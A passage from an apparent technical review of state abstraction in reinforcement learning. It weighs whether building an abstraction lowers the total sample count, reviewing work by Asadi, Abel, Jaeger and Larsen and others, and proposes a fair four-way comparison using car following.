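| Moving a point around puddles to a goal | 2 | 4,000 | Reached the goal within a few episodes | Did not reach it reliably |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 1,000 | Learned quickly | Learned quickly |
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | 8 | 10,000 | Landed reliably after about 50 episodes | Failed with eight times the data |

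Asadi and colleagues report the samples used to build the abstraction separately from the learning curves, and they do not count the samples used to produce the labelling policy. In these single-task tests, the abstraction can't lower the total because building it requires a policy that already does the task, unless a person or a conventional controller supplies that policy and no samples are needed to learn it.

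Their transfer tests are a fairer use of the idea. For the puddle task, they built the abstraction from three of four possible goals and tested it on the fourth. For the spacecraft, they built it with a reward that gave credit for approaching the landing site and tested it without that credit. They believed no known algorithm had solved this version from scratch. Q-learning with the abstraction landed the spacecraft in four out of five attempts after 500 episodes.

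Abel's thesis adds a comparison with three other ways of representing the spacecraft's state: two kinds of fixed grid, and features from a deep Q-network trained on the same task. Q-learning did not learn to land with any of them. Neither source compares the method with a deep learner that trains for longer, which would be the natural comparison today.

Their theorem suggests how the building cost might grow. It limits the difference between the labelling policy and the abstract one by the sum of three terms, for the training error, the flexibility of the network, and the number n of building samples. The last of these is

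$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

or about 0.04 for 4,000 samples and a 5 per cent chance of failure. The state dimension does not appear in it, so the cost of labelled data need not grow exponentially with dimension. The theorem assumes that the learner later meets the same mix of states as in the building data. It does not cover the cost of obtaining the labelling policy, which may well grow with dimension.

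In the puddle task, about 500 samples for building the abstraction were enough for Q-learning to reach the goal in roughly half the runs. Asadi and colleagues did not repeat this measurement on the other tasks, so their results don't show how the number of samples needed to build the abstraction changes from 2 to 4 to 8 state variables.

### Partition learning in UPPAAL Stratego

Engineers have used UPPAAL Stratego, a tool for designing and checking controllers, for traffic lights, storm-water ponds, floor heating and fleets of mobile robots. The tool builds its abstraction while it learns, by dividing a continuous state space into regions and then splitting them further. In *Reinforcement learning for discretized Euclidean MDPs*, Jaeger and Larsen analyse the simpler case of a fixed partition. They prove that the learned costs approach the true ones as the regions shrink, if the dynamics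 are continuous and future costs are discounted.

Without discounting, a finer partition may not help at all. In one counterexample, a system drifts into one of two traps and stays there. One trap costs nothing, and the other costs 1 at every step. If one region of the partition straddles the edge of the costly trap, and the model represents that region by a point just outside, the model contains an escape route that the real system does not have. Over an unlimited run the model always escapes and ends in the zero-cost trap, so its average cost is zero from every starting point, however small the regions are. The example disproved a conjecture from earlier work on the tool. Jaeger and Larsen show that the error disappears if, roughly speaking, every state has some chance of leading to the same part of the space.

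This result matters for machines that can break or get stuck. If a region contains both the state of a car about to leave the road and the state of one that has just left it, the accident may be reversible in the model.

Jaeger and Larsen tested fixed partitions of 100 to 10,000 regions on a point moving in a square, a system with two state variables. The learned costs hardly changed beyond 1,600 regions. Jaeger and Larsen assume unlimited simulated data and did not test a learner without a partition. They leave how best to combine learning with splitting for future work.

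### Abstractions that train alongside the policy

In deep reinforcement learning, an abstraction can be learned from the same samples as the policy, so the learning curve already includes the samples used to build it. Senapati and Hanna (2026) learn an input mask this way, and its success is good evidence that a learner can find and ignore irrelevant inputs with few additional samples. But the mask only saved the extra samples that the distractor variables required, and Senapati and Hanna had added those variables themselves. On a real machine, the saving depends on how many of the measurements are irrelevant.

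Ota and colleagues got poor results from compressing a simulated walker's observations, which suggests that some robots may have almost nothing to discard. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) instead used a bottleneck to compress the network's internal features. It mostly did no harm once it was wide enough, but it did not clearly reduce the number of samples needed.

Tiwari and colleagues (2025) improved learning by adding a special layer to SAC. The layer doesn't merge states, so the improvement supports exploiting structure over shrinking the state space.

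The table compares the tests on the three points that decide whether a result bears on total samples.

| Test | Building cost counted? | State dimension varied? | Strong baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, driving | Not stated | No | Partly: standard algorithms without the exploratory data |
| Abel, grid worlds | No | No | Partly: standard methods for small tables |
| Asadi and colleagues, continuous control | No | Only between different tasks | No: mainly linear Q-learning |
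| Jaeger and Larsen, moving point | No | No | None |
| Senapati and Hanna, input mask | Yes | No: always 40 distractors | Yes |
| Todorov and Sabatelli, bottleneck | Yes | Only between different tasks | Yes |
| Grooten and colleagues, sparse first layer | Yes | Yes, by adding noise | Yes |

The last row, from 2023, comes closest to a full test because Grooten and colleagues trained the sparse and ordinary networks for the same number of steps at several input sizes. However, they varied only the number of useless inputs, not the size of the physical system.

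### A comparison that counts every sample

A fair test would train the same learning algorithm under four conditions at each state dimension. The first learner would train directly on the full state. The second would build an abstraction and then use it, and its sample count would include every sample used, including those for any labelling policy and tuning runs. The third would train on the full state but start with the second learner's data in its replay buffer, to separate the benefit of grouping states from the benefit of extra data. The fourth would be given the right abstraction at the start. The difference in sample count between the first and fourth learners is the most that abstraction could save, and the difference between the second and fourth is the number of samples needed to find the abstraction.

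Car following suits the test because its state can grow while the task hardly changes. Tracking 1, 4 or 16 cars ahead gives 3, 9 or 33 state quantities, but a good policy probably needs only five: the controlled car's own speed and two for each of the two nearest cars. There are 126 ways to choose 5 quantities from 9, and about 237,000 ways to choose them from 33. If the same data could be used to test every choice, the number of samples needed to find the right five would grow with the logarithm of the number of choices, which is about 2.5 times larger for 33 quantities than for 9. Abstraction would then lower the total at high dimension if the direct learner's sample count grew faster than that.

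The test should also include a system in which every quantity matters, such as the arm with a motor in every joint. The builder would have little to discard there, so it should need at least as many samples in total as the direct learner. If it needed fewer, the saving would have to come from something other than a smaller state space, such as better exploration during the building phase.
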